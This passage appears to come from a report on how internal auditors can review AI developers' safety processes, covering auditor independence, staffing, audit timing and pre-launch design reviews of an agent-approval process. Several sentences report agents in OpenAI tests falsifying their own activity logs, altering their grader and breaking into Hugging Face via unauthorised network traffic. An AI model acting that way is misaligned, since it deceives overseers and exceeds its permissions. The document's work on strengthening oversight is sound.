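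If a team cannot separate its advisers from its auditors, an outside auditor can review the later audit or repeat part of it. This is probably the best protection available to a small team, but it costs money and exposes sensitive information to another organisation. It can also take too long. The developer in the example has seven weeks between the revision and the release and could easily spend most of them on a contract and security checks, so it would need to have an outside reviewer ready before the revision.

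Rotating auditors is useful over several years but does little for a process that is only thirteen weeks old. The Basel Committee recommends moving auditors between tasks from time to time, where practicable, because routine work can dull their judgement. Banks may also move staff between internal audit and other departments under a written policy. At an AI developer, a researcher who joined the audit team would bring recent knowledge but could not audit their old team's work for a while. Moving the only AI specialist onto other audits would leave someone less knowledgeable in charge of the risk review.

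### How a 12-month rule would bind a team of five

Suppose the audit team in the example has five members: the chief audit executive, two auditors who used to work at banks, and two AI specialists. One of the AI specialists is a former safety engineer who led the design of the risk review before moving to internal audit on 1 March. The other is a security specialist who was hired from outside the company and has never worked on the review.

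Under the IIA's presumption, the safety engineer should not audit the review until the following March, by which time the developer might have released about three more major models. The security specialist is therefore the only person on the team who can audit the technical parts before 31 May.

In early April, the safety team asks internal audit for help with the revision. The chief audit executive might send the security specialist, who knows the subject and has a free week. But if the specialist spends that week rewriting the questions about passwords, internal audit may have nobody left who can credibly audit those questions.

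A cautious company might apply the 12-month rule to advice as well, although the IIA does not. The security specialist could not then audit the review until the following April, and each new piece of advice would restart the 12 months. The developer first revised the review after six weeks. If it kept revising the review that often and the specialist advised every time, the specialist could never audit it.

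It would be better to send the safety engineer, who cannot audit the review anyway. The IIA requires auditors to disclose any possible conflict before advising on their former responsibilities. That would be easy here because the safety team already knows about the engineer's old job. The security specialist could then audit the review with one of the former bank auditors, who would not need much technical knowledge to compare approval times with the system logs. The engineer could answer their questions like any other employee, but would not choose the tests or edit the conclusions. An outside specialist could check the finished work.

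This plan depends heavily on the security specialist. If that person fell ill in May, the chief audit executive would have to find an outsider quickly or tell the board that nobody had audited the technical parts. The IIA's *Two Way Mapping*, which compares its 2017 and 2024 rules, describes some flexibility for teams short of resources. In exceptional circumstances, they can meet the aim of a rule in another way if the chief audit executive documents and explains the change. For example, the safety engineer might run a technical test, which an outsider would then repeat. A developer that needed this exception before every release should hire another specialist.

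If the head of safety resigned and the chief audit executive agreed to run the risk review for a few months, an outsider would have to provide assurance on the review during that time and for the next 12 months. The developer would be paying five auditors but could not use any of them for this work. The charter should bar the chief audit executive from running the review, even temporarily.

### In-house, co-sourced or outsourced

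A small team could avoid some of these conflicts by using outsiders. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit and rate the risks of each, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Risk to independence | Risk of missing expertise | Risk to information security | Risk of high cost or inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
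| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company well and can check whether a fix is still working a year later. They use the developer's own secure systems, so confidential material does not have to leave the company. But customers and regulators may not trust a company's employees to judge it. The safety team is the easiest place to find auditors with technical skill, but people recruited from it need a cooling-off period before they audit work they were involved in.

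An outside firm can start quickly because it already has trained auditors and established methods. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. A young AI developer could follow the same path. But outsiders have limited access to the company and limited knowledge of how it works, which matters most when they do all the auditing. They might approve a control that is documented but not used in practice.

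Co-sourcing, which adds outside specialists to the company's own team, looks best in the ratings. The company can let only its own auditors see the most sensitive evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This protected Anthropic's secrets but would have made a careless or misleading response harder to catch. A developer could reduce that weakness by having its internal auditors check the responses against the original records before an outsider relied on them.

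The low cost rating for co-sourcing may be optimistic for a team of five. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that co-sourcing takes more coordination and can leave people unsure who is responsible for a finding. The Basel Committee expects a bank's head of audit to supervise outside experts and make sure the bank's own auditors learn from them. These duties could take up much of a chief audit executive's time just before a release. Co-sourcing is still probably the best choice for the developer in the example, because two AI specialists cannot cover both design advice and assurance for long.

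The developer could also borrow an engineer from a research team that does not use the risk review. The Basel Committee calls such people guest auditors and applies the same expectations to them as to outside experts. A guest already knows the systems and has permission to see them. But a guest who will soon return to the research department may not want to upset its managers.

### Audit firms have something to sell

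An outside firm can also face a self-review threat. Gomez and colleagues note that the risk is greater when the firm also sells consulting or software. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a firm that agrees to a narrow audit of an AI developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report. The firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design those controls, and customers may read the report as approval of the whole system even if the audit left out major risks.

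Desai points out that the White House accord does not define independence or specify how companies should handle auditors' conflicts of interest, and wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start. The article discloses that Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would probably gain customers from stricter rules. Desai's warning about firms that audit their own designs is still sound, and it is consistent with the IIA's and GAO's rules.

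Other firms are also advising boards on the accord. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) discusses how directors can oversee AI more actively. EY sells both consulting and assurance, and one contributor is a partner in its risk consulting business. A board can use such advice, but should notice when an adviser recommends a service it sells.

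A developer can deal with much of this in its contracts. The chief audit executive, not the safety team, should choose the outside auditor, set the scope and pay the fee from the audit budget. The report should list what the auditor left out. The contract could also bar the firm from auditing any process it has advised on, and require the audit committee to approve any other work it does for the company. These terms would narrow the choice of firms in a field with few experts. If only two suitable firms are available, the developer should decide before the design work starts which will advise and which will audit.

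## Deciding what to review first, when and how often

In the invented example, the audit team of five cannot examine every safety process before the release on 31 May, even with an outside reviewer available. Only the security specialist can audit the technical parts of the risk review. The chief audit executive has to decide what the team will examine, in what order and how often, and the board has to approve the plan.

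### Planning by risk

Risk-based planning sends auditors where the residual risk (the risk that remains after existing controls) is highest, whereas some organisations audit every department in turn. In the process Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors learn what the organisation wants to achieve and how much risk it will accept, then list the main risks and score them by likelihood and impact. They draw up an "audit universe", an inventory of everything they could audit, and choose from it to make a plan, typically for the next 12 months.

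Auditors build the inventory by tracing how a harm could happen and marking each point where a control might stop it. In the example, an agent might find a password in a shared folder, use it to open the payroll records and copy them before anyone noticed. The form's question about passwords, the approver, the software lock, the agent's permissions or an alert from the system logs could each prevent that, so each is a candidate for an audit. An auditor with little time might begin with the approval and the lock, because even a well-designed form doesn't help if an agent can start without it.

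The scores can put audits in the wrong order. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented list of risks, in which cyberattacks by outside users, theft of model weights and help with weapons of mass destruction score 15 each. Misuse of an unreleased model inside the company, the closest match to the risk in the example, scores 8, and its entry has no date of assessment. An auditor working down that list would reach the risk review last, even though a low score for a risk that nobody has examined is mostly a guess. The scores also leave out timing. If a release in thirteen weeks depends on a process, that process may deserve an audit before one that addresses a larger risk on which no decision is pending.

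A few audits can take up most of a small team's year. In a sample plan from the same paper, an audit of tests for hacking ability takes 100 working days, an audit of the filters that block harmful answers takes another 100, and an audit of incident response takes 80. Two AI specialists have roughly 440 working days a year between them, which must also cover any requests for advice or urgent reviews.

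### Which findings last longest

Gomez and colleagues sort audits at AI developers into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour, including whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should. System-level audits cover the technical environment around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, on what information, and who can overrule them. Gomez and colleagues rate each level by how fast its findings go out of date, what it costs and how much it delays a release.

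| Level | What it might examine in the example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of the new version's hacking ability are sound | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether the lock really stops an unapproved agent | Moderate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people approve agents, and can refuse | Slow | Low | Low |
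| All three together | Whether sound test results lead to sound approvals that the lock enforces | Slow | High | Medium |

Findings from model-level audits go out of date fast because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the next version may behave differently. These audits also need specialists, who are scarce. Much of what they require is already in place, though, since many developers have outsiders test their models before release. System-level auditors can borrow established methods from computer security, and governance audits rely mostly on interviews and documents.

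None of the levels is enough on its own. Even a control that always blocks actions without approval does not help if the approvers rely on a test that missed the model's strongest capability. An auditor who has checked only the model cannot tell whether someone could steal its weights.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the governance rating looks optimistic for a new process. Gomez and colleagues expect governance findings to last because companies rarely change who decides what. But AI developers change this fairly often, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. If the 12 April revision gives approval power to different people, a March finding about the approvers will be out of date after six weeks.

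For the risk review, the security specialist should probably start with governance and the system. The specialist could take the model's test results from the people who already produce them and check only that the approvers used the latest results and understood them.

### How often to audit

Revising an audit plan takes much less work than carrying out an audit, and the chief audit executive does most of it. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with regular updates the minimum for an AI developer. They point to how fast the use of Anthropic's model in cyberattacks changed. In August 2025, the company described attacks in which people using the model still closely directed operations. In November, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

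Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three. A yearly audit is affordable, and staff know when to expect it. But a developer would release roughly three major models between audits. Because of staff turnover and growth, many of the people running a process might also have arrived since the last audit. Anthropic, for example, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

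Quarterly audits would nearly match the pace of releases. Gomez and colleagues found them rare even in high-risk industries, because a formal audit takes weeks of work on both sides. At a developer, the safety staff who run the process would also have to handle the interviews and document requests. The paper reserves quarterly audits for areas that have had a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability, where auditors need to confirm more than once that a fix has lasted.

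An ad hoc review is a single, unscheduled audit of something urgent, and it gives limited assurance. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, estimates that one takes six to eight weeks, but a review of an AI developer's systems could take more or less time. Each review also displaces work the board had already approved, and may burden a team still dealing with the incident that prompted it.

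In continuous auditing, software checks controls automatically as events occur. A short program at the developer could compare every agent's start time with its approval time and alert the auditor to any agent that started before approval. No one would need to request logs or hold interviews. Building such a system costs money and takes skills that many audit teams lack, and the system gathers a lot of sensitive data in one place.

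Minkkinen and colleagues (2022, cited by Gomez and colleagues) object that automated audit tools need auditing too, as would any tools used to audit them, in a potential "infinite regress". In practice, a person can end the regress with little work. Every month, an auditor could start a harmless agent without approval to see whether the alert arrives, then check a few ordinary runs by hand.

False records are harder to deal with. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who controls the pace of AI development, recounts that agents in OpenAI's tests falsified their own activity logs and altered the program that graded them. An audit tool should therefore read only logs that the agents cannot write to.

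Continuous auditing can also blur the auditor's role. If the safety team starts to rely on the auditor's alerts to catch early starts, the program becomes one of that team's controls, and the auditor would be checking their own work. GAO's rules against ongoing monitoring by government auditors address this problem. The safety team should run its own alert, and the auditor should test it. A program of this kind also can't judge whether the answers on an approved form made sense.

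Some auditors use "continuous assurance" for a different arrangement, in which human reviewers work alongside a project team for months. These reviewers would notice changes that someone visiting once a year would miss. But the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding auditors among a developer's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026).

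### Too early or too late

A manager can reasonably object to an audit in a process's first month. The team is still learning and may change its form weekly. Once an auditor has documented how the form works, every change reopens the audit, so staff may keep a bad question to avoid that. The auditor will probably report problems the team already knows about. Directors who hear that internal audit "has looked at" the process may also take this as approval, even if the auditor only read a draft.

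Delaying a review also carries risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face. An auditor who waits for a process to settle may also wait indefinitely, as the OCC warned in the Wells Fargo case.

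British experience with very large public projects suggests another reason to review early. *Lessons learned* (2025), from the National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, describes pressure to start such projects quickly. Where the government committed to budgets and timetables before it understood the work, costs sometimes rose sharply or the project ran late. An AI developer makes a similar commitment when it announces a release date before anyone has examined its safety process. Any finding by its auditors could then make it miss a date it has promised publicly.

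Auditors can divide the work into stages and match each stage to a decision, though both sides of this argument tend to picture one audit with one conclusion. The developer's staff rely on the risk review from its first day, and they rely on it more for some decisions than for others. Letting one agent work on a few test files requires much less evidence than releasing the model to the public.

### Gateway reviews

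The British government has reviewed risky projects in stages since 2001. A small team from outside the project examines it before each main decision, or "gate". The early gates cover whether the project is needed and how to deliver it, and Gate 3 comes before the government commits to a contract. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) now runs the system.

Gate 4, just before a service goes live, is the closest equivalent to a model release. Under NISTA's *Gate 4 Review*, reviewers check that the necessary tests are complete, that the organisation has tried out its fallback plans and that someone has recorded the remaining defects. They also assess the risk of going ahead with unresolved problems. At an AI developer, the review would include checking that staff can withdraw a model quickly and have practised doing it. After launch, Gate 5 reviewers compare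 the results with what the project promised at Gate 4 (NISTA's *Gate 5 Review* (2026)).

NISTA calls a gate review a snapshot and warns that it does not replace a full audit opinion on how well a project manages its risks. Reviewers rate a project by how severe and urgent its risks are, according to NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report*. A director can act on such a rating more easily than on a long list of missing documents.

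*Assurance for high risk projects* (National Audit Office, 2010) reports that reviewers had completed 1,228 Gateway reviews of high-risk projects by March 2009, at about £40,000 each. Project leaders valued the reviews, partly because preparing for one made them sort out problems. The National Audit Office found strong evidence that independent reviews had helped individual projects, but said the benefit was hard to quantify.

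It also found that some projects had skipped mandatory review gates. Project leaders assessed their own project's risk, which determined how much scrutiny it got, and some thought people could manipulate the answers. Long gaps could pass between reviews, and reviewers sometimes relied too much on informed opinion rather than hard evidence.

In 2011 the government set up a stronger central body, the Major Projects Authority. It could not stop a project or withdraw its money, but project leaders had to carry out its recommendations or formally declare why they had not. The Treasury also wanted to see a review before it continued funding a project. The government dismantled its huge IT programme for the National Health Service after one of these reviews. The National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012) credits the Authority with influencing decisions to halt some projects. It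 also reports that the Authority had 40 percent fewer staff than its predecessor and trouble scheduling reviews on time, and that nobody was measuring what the reviews achieved.

Figures from Australia look better. The Global Infrastructure Hub's *Gateway Review Process* reports that about one in five projects there had problems serious enough to hold them up when reviews began, and almost none did five years later. Projects may have improved, but project teams may also have learned what reviewers wanted to see, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The figures have no comparison group that could help distinguish these explanations. In New Zealand, the Office of the Auditor-General's *Benefits delivered by Gateway reviews* found that reviews had helped individual projects, but that nobody had measured the reviews' overall effectiveness. It cites British analysis that found cost savings.

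This evidence modestly supports staged reviews, but it comes from construction and IT projects that mostly run for years. An AI developer can learn more from the weaknesses. If staff can skip a gate, some will, so the software lock should prevent an agent from starting until its stage of review is complete. The chief audit executive, not the team that owns the process, should decide how much scrutiny the process gets. Review reports should also go to the board automatically. In New Zealand, most of the Treasury sees a Gateway report only if the project's sponsor chooses to share it (Office of the Auditor-General's *About Gateway reviews*).

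### What newly listed companies may postpone

American securities rules also phase in assurance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. In 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission decided to let newly listed companies leave both the assessment and the opinion out of their first annual report. The JOBS Act of 2012 gave smaller newly listed companies up to five years before they needed the auditor's opinion.

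Investors still have some protection in the meantime, because an outside auditor examines the accounts and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports. A developer could similarly require a named executive to certify a safety process before there is a record to audit.

The grace period itself is a poor example for AI developers to follow. Its length is fixed regardless of what the company plans to do, so a developer with a year's grace could release three models before anyone tested the process behind them. Nothing equivalent to the audited accounts would provide assurance in the meantime. Grace periods can also be extended, and the New York Stock Exchange has proposed lengthening one from one year to five.

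### Matching each stage to a decision

The design review comes before anyone uses the process. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one or two early cases from start to finish with the people who handled them. An operating test covers several weeks of one version of the process. A full audit covers design and operation over a longer period, including what happened after earlier findings.

| Stage | Decision it can support | What nobody knows yet | Who accepts the remaining risk |
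|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Start using the process, for agents with narrow access | Whether staff will follow it | Head of research, with the head of safety's written agreement |
| Walkthrough | Carry on, with somewhat wider access | Whether the cases were typical | Head of research, with the head of safety's written agreement |
| Operating test | Release the model, with extra safeguards | Whether staff will keep it up, and whether rare failures will occur | Chief executive, after the board committee has heard from the auditor |
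| Full audit | Rely on the process for later releases | Whether very rare failures will occur | Chief executive, with the board committee's approval |

The auditor never accepts the risk, because that is a management decision. Under the IIA's standards, a chief audit executive who thinks management has accepted too much risk must raise it with senior managers and then, if they do not resolve it, with the board. Each acceptance should name the one person who made it, state what they knew and expire on a fixed date. Otherwise an executive could accept the risk of a few agents with narrow access in March, and staff could cite that approval in May for a hundred agents with access to everything.

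The National Audit Office's 2025 recommendations for very large projects include a similar idea, that the government might fund a project only as far as its next stage. A developer can grant permissions in stages in the same way. The lock could give agents access to test files after the design review and to a few internal systems after the walkthrough.

Each stage could give managers another chance to claim the auditors' approval. The best protection is to state the decision in the report's first line. For example, managers would find it difficult to quote "This review supports use by agents that can open test files only" as an endorsement of the release.

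### A schedule for the risk review

Suppose the chief audit executive orders an ad hoc review on 1 March, the day the requirement takes effect. A six-week review would produce its report on 12 April, just as the safety team was replacing the version reviewed, and an eight-week review would produce it two weeks after that, on 26 April. Either way, the auditors would have spent most of their time on runs of the old version.

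Starting on 12 April would not solve the problem. A six-week review would end on 24 May, leaving the board a week to decide, and an eight-week one would end on 7 June, after the release.

The auditors can avoid both problems by starting earlier and doing less each time.

| Date | Work | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 February | Design review of the first version | Whether to start using it on 1 March |
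| 8–19 March | Walkthrough of two early runs | Whether to widen access, and what to fix in the revision |
| 1–9 April | Design review of the changes only | Whether to adopt the revision on 12 April |
| 12 April–17 May | Operating test of the revised version | None yet |
| 18–24 May | Draft report, management's reply and any dispute | None yet |
| 25 May | Report to the board committee | Whether to release on 31 May |
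| July to early September | Full audit | Whether to rely on the review for the next release |

By 17 May, the revised version would have run about seven of its ten times. The former bank auditors could have compared approvals with start times within days of each run, instead of collecting everything at the end. They would have found each of the two early starts soon after it happened, with time to ask why, and the auditor would not have needed to request two more weeks in mid-May.

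The full audit would finish before the next major release, which would come around 18 September if the developer kept to a 110-day interval. If the review kept running at the same rate, the auditors would have about 26 runs of the revised version by mid-August.

This schedule requires the safety team to give the auditors the final text of the revision by 1 April and to hold back minor changes between 12 April and 31 May. Urgent repairs should still go ahead, because a known hole should not be left open for the auditors' convenience. The schedule also depends on the security specialist, who works on every stage up to the release. If a second process needed the same kind of audit that spring, the chief audit executive would have to bring in someone from outside or tell the board that one of the two would go unaudited.

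Some events should prompt a repeat review, whatever the schedule:

- If the safety team changes who approves agents, what the form asks about access or what the lock enforces, the auditors should review the new design and begin the operating test again.
- If an agent starts without approval, they should find the cause and check every other run of that version.
- If an approved agent causes harm or nearly does, they should carry out an ad hoc review, starting with what the approvers knew.
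- If the model crosses a capability threshold or its agents get new tools, they should repeat the design review, because the old questions may no longer fit.
- If the number of runs doubles or most of the approvers leave, they should do another walkthrough.
- If another developer discloses a serious failure, as OpenAI did in July 2026, they should ask whether the same thing could happen here.

Minor changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the form, should not trigger a review. The chief audit executive should consult the safety team but make the final decision on whether a change is minor, because the team has an incentive to call every change minor in the weeks before a launch.

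### The accord's deadlines

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to a schedule of their own. The White House published five commitments after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December 2026, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also covered. According to Stan, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

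The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish, so an auditor could accept the job in December and report in 2028 without the company missing a deadline.

The auditors will also arrive a month before the standards, so in December they cannot yet conclude that a company meets them. There is no accepted outside standard to use instead. Krywko reports that nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves.

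The auditor could still do some useful work that month. They could describe which controls exist and who runs them, without giving assurance. They could also test whether staff have followed the company's published safety framework, which was in force long before the accord, and point out where the roadmap lacks dates or names. An early start gives outsiders time to pass security checks and meet the staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters more than access to documents.

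But if a company has a knowledgeable auditor on contract in December and standards due in January, it may ask the auditor to help write them. This would create a self-review threat, because the auditor would later be assessing its own work. A company that wants help with drafting should hire a second firm.

Similarly, if the board committee meets on 31 January to review compliance with standards that took effect that day, it will have no record of compliance to review. The directors could instead conduct a design review, asking whether the standards are demanding enough, who chose them and which existing controls fall short. They could then schedule an operating test for the spring and refuse to describe the January meeting as proof that the controls work.

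The order of the deadlines is acceptable for a first attempt, but it would have been better to set the standards first and add a date for the auditors' first report. The auditors should also report on whether each company's minimum standards are adequate.

### Time to build and time to check

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of model. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

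If the first number shrinks while the second does not, the developer may be building up what the paper calls review debt, where it trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems and open questions left by the last one. The developer would also publish a rule in advance stating what reviewers must complete before its next major step.

The first developer to adopt the proposal could publish the numbers and the rule without revealing technical secrets or slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a binding pause only later, by contract, because a company that bound itself alone could lose ground to rivals. Until then, publication alone would not delay any release.

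A developer could also distort the numbers by starting the first clock late or narrowing the review until it was easy to finish. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks, and the developer to keep them openly until a supervisor exists. Until then, internal auditors could hold the original timestamps. Executives might also treat a short checking time as an achievement and press reviewers to beat it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the numbers do not measure safety, since the length of a review does not determine its quality.

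Its evidence is mostly theory and comparison with older institutions such as bank supervision, plus one case in which OpenAI took two months to understand what its agents were doing. This is enough to justify recording the delay between a warning sign and a proper assessment, but not enough to determine how long a delay is too long.

The idea applies to safety processes as well as models. The developer in the example built the second version of its risk review in six weeks. Under the schedule above, the auditors would not finish a full audit of that version until early September, about 21 weeks after its introduction. If the safety team substantially revised the review again in July, the September release would depend on another short operating test.

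## Reviewing a safety process before it is in use

The auditors in the example carry out their design review from 8 to 26 February, before anyone has completed a form. The security specialist and one of the former bank auditors have access to the draft policy, a test copy of the software and the people who will use them, but there are no past reviews to examine.

METR has done similar work for OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach a dangerous level of capability. Gomez and colleagues explain that METR reviewed the method and made recommendations using only documents, without access to the model's weights or running its own tests. METR could therefore judge the plan for the tests, but not how staff carried them out.

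### Stating the aim and choosing criteria

The auditors begin by writing down what the process is for and which failure it should prevent. The aim should be specific enough to test, such as that no new model version runs as an agent until someone independent has judged its access acceptable. A draft policy might instead say that the review "supports responsible use of agents", which nobody could test. The failure to prevent is an agent that can reach passwords, data or outside systems its approver did not know about. The heads of research and safety should both agree to this wording. If they can't, they probably disagree about what the process is for, and the auditors can record that as their first finding.

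Next, the auditors need criteria, and they have to assemble these themselves because no accepted standard exists. The developer's safety framework is the obvious place to start because the company has already committed to it, but its wording may be too vague to test.

The EU's Code of Practice separates risk monitoring from research and product development. This suggests that whoever approves an agent should not be in charge of its launch, although the Code does not mention approval forms for agents. Other industries have similar rules. Banks, for example, do not let traders confirm their own trades. Auditors who borrow such a rule should explain why it fits an AI developer, since a bank usually has a much better idea of how much damage a mistake would do.

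Auditors can also use the process owner's claims as criteria. If the head of safety has told the board that no agent can start without approval, the auditors can try to start one without it. Managers can hardly object to a test of their own claims, but those claims cover only the problems they thought of.

Management should comment on the criteria, because it may know that one of them is unworkable, but it should not write them. A safety team might suggest, for example, that every agent must have a completed form, and the process would meet that criterion even if nobody read the forms.

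Canada's Phoenix payroll system shows what can happen when managers decide how much testing is enough. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the Auditor General said that the department in charge had removed critical pay functions, cut back testing and dropped a pilot to meet its budget and timetable. Executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because of major defects, according to a summary of the audit by NIK, Poland's national audit office. The department never tested the system as a whole. An outside firm reviewed the system's readiness, but it finished on 27 January 2016, two days before a meeting of 30 senior officials and shortly before the launch (Auditor General of Canada, 2018).

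In *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the Auditor General of Canada concluded that the decision to launch the system was wrong, and recommended that internal auditors give the department's top official assurance about how such projects are governed and managed. The department agreed, and one of its officials admitted to a House of Commons committee that there were "serious flaws" in the planning.

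Internal auditors could have been overruled too, but the pilot would have been harder to drop quietly if a board had already approved it as a criterion. In the example, the auditors should set their criteria before they see how the process performs, and give the board committee the final list along with any criterion that management asked them to remove.

### Following one case from start to finish

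The auditors then choose a realistic case and follow it through every step. Suppose a research team wants the new model version to tidy up a code library overnight, which requires access to a shared folder and a server account. A researcher describes the task on the form, a member of the safety team reads the form, and a manager approves it. The lock then lets the agent start.

At each step, the auditors ask who does the work, what that person knows at the time and what happens if they say no. They also list every point where someone could skip the step or override it, and every task that belongs to nobody. In this case the list might include the following:

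- The researcher could give the agent wider access after the manager has approved it.
- An administrator could switch the lock off.
- The manager could be away, with no named stand-in.
- Nobody has the job of checking that a running agent stays within its limits.

The auditors should try the first two on a test system instead of asking whether they are possible, because people who wrote a policy tend to describe the software as they intended it to work.

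Reviewers need to calculate how much staff time the process will take. If the safety team expects two or three forms a week and each takes half a day to read properly, one specialist needs a day to a day and a half. But if researchers submit ten forms in the week before a launch, the same specialist will need the whole week and will probably start skimming.

The auditors also check whether someone who wasn't involved in a decision could reconstruct it from the records months later. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had trouble with this when it introduced a new system for patients' health records, which went live at a health centre in North Chicago in March 2024. The VA Office of Inspector General later tried to establish whether staff and the contractor, Oracle Health, had followed the procedures for testing the system's connections to other software. Its report, *Documentation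 Deficiencies for Electronic Health Record (EHR) Interface Testing* (2025), describes gaps in the paperwork. By then the centre had been using the system for sixteen months. Auditors who review record-keeping before launch can still get it changed.

### What evidence to ask for

Gomez and colleagues list examples of evidence for each phase of a model's life, with a test that auditors could apply to each. Several of the tests require a record of past use because they are meant for processes already in operation. The last column of this table adapts the tests to a risk review that nobody has used yet.

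| Phase | Examples of evidence | Test of a working process | Test before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, board minutes, stated limits on risk | Find decisions that the framework stopped or changed | Ask who could stop an agent under the draft policy, and on what grounds |
| Data governance | Records of where training data came from and what staff filtered out | Trace a worrying output back to its source | Usually outside this review |
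| Model development | Saved versions of the model, logs of changes to code | Confirm that the version tested for safety is the one in use | Get approval for one version, then try to start another |
| Evaluation before release | Full reports from people who attacked the model, results of capability tests | Check that testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities | Check that approvers will receive the full results and can interpret them |
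| Monitoring after release | Activity logs, incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes | Start a harmless agent on a test system and see what the logs record |

The model development test is particularly useful here because the form might name one version of the model while the lock checks only that an approved form exists. Staff could then use an old approval to start a newer, more capable version, and every record would look correct.

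An auditor with only three weeks cannot collect everything on the list. The draft policy, the lock's settings and the latest capability results matter most for the risk review. Board minutes can wait, unless directors set a limit on internal use that is missing from the draft policy.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who will use a process talk through an invented event while the auditors change the circumstances. The exercise takes an afternoon and puts no system at risk. Gomez and colleagues include the results among the evidence for an audit of incident response.

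The auditors in the example might describe a Friday evening when an attacker is inside the company's network. An engineer wants the new model to search the logs as an agent, but the approver is on a flight. One participant says they would ask an administrator to switch off the lock, while another says they would wait until Monday, and both think they are following the policy.

Exercises are good at exposing this kind of gap, where people have different ideas of who may decide. They show little about how people behave under real pressure, since all the participants know that the auditors are watching and that no launch is at risk. They also do not test the software, so a participant who is completely confident that the lock will hold may be wrong.

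### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, staff run the new process on old cases. The auditors might take twelve agents that research teams ran last year, two of which accessed files they should not have. For each agent, the auditors reconstruct what the team knew before running it, use that to fill in the new form, and give the form to approvers who do not know how the case ended.

The auditors should count false alarms as well as catches. If the approvers stopped both of the bad cases but also eight of the ten harmless ones, the review would block ten of the twelve agents, and researchers would soon look for a way around it. The auditors should also have two approvers review some of the same forms separately. If the approvers often disagree, the questions are probably too vague or the approvers need training.

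Two bad cases are too few to support a detection rate. Old records may lack facts that the new form requires, and someone filling the gap from memory will tend to remember whatever turned out to matter. Designers can also build a process around past failures without noticing, which is a risk in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident too. Because the cases come from weaker models, a replay cannot show whether the form covers abilities that no earlier model had.

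### Running the new process alongside the old one

Until 1 March, research teams in the example ask someone in safety for an informal opinion before they start an agent. For two weeks in February, they could also complete the new form, but only the informal opinion would count. The auditors would then compare the two decisions.

A parallel trial runs the new process alongside the old one on current cases and real workloads, so it gives the best estimate of how long the forms take to complete and which questions people misunderstand. Each disagreement between the two processes is worth investigating individually, because the old process may be wrong. For the same reason, the auditors should not treat agreement with the old process as success.

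The trial's main weakness is that decisions made under the new process have no consequences. A researcher has no reason to argue with a refusal that does not count, and an approver can refuse without annoying anyone. The trial also doubles the paperwork, which encourages people to copy answers from one process to the other. At two or three cases a week, it would produce about five comparisons.

In a pilot, one team uses the new process for real. This would show more about how people respond to a refusal, but it would also expose that team to any fault in the design. That risk can be a reason to run a pilot on low-risk cases first, but it was not a good reason to cancel the Phoenix pilot and expose everyone to any such fault instead.

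### A rapid review at the Global Fund

The Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General began rapid assurance reviews in 2025. They cover processes that managers are still designing or that support decisions too urgent for an ordinary audit. The first published review, *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025), examined how the Fund, after its donor income became uncertain, had cut grants already promised to countries.

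Staff first applied a formula. They estimated how much of each grant would remain unspent on 30 June 2025 and cut that amount by 16 percent, or $1.6 billion in total. They then adjusted the results for countries' circumstances, which restored about $170 million. The final cut was $1.43 billion, 11 percent of the original budgets, and the whole process took six and a half weeks.

The reviewers checked the assumptions and data, whether staff had applied the formula consistently, how they had made the adjustments and what they had told the Fund's governing bodies. They did not assess whether the formula was good, because managers had already discussed it with the board. The review also excluded the announcements to countries.

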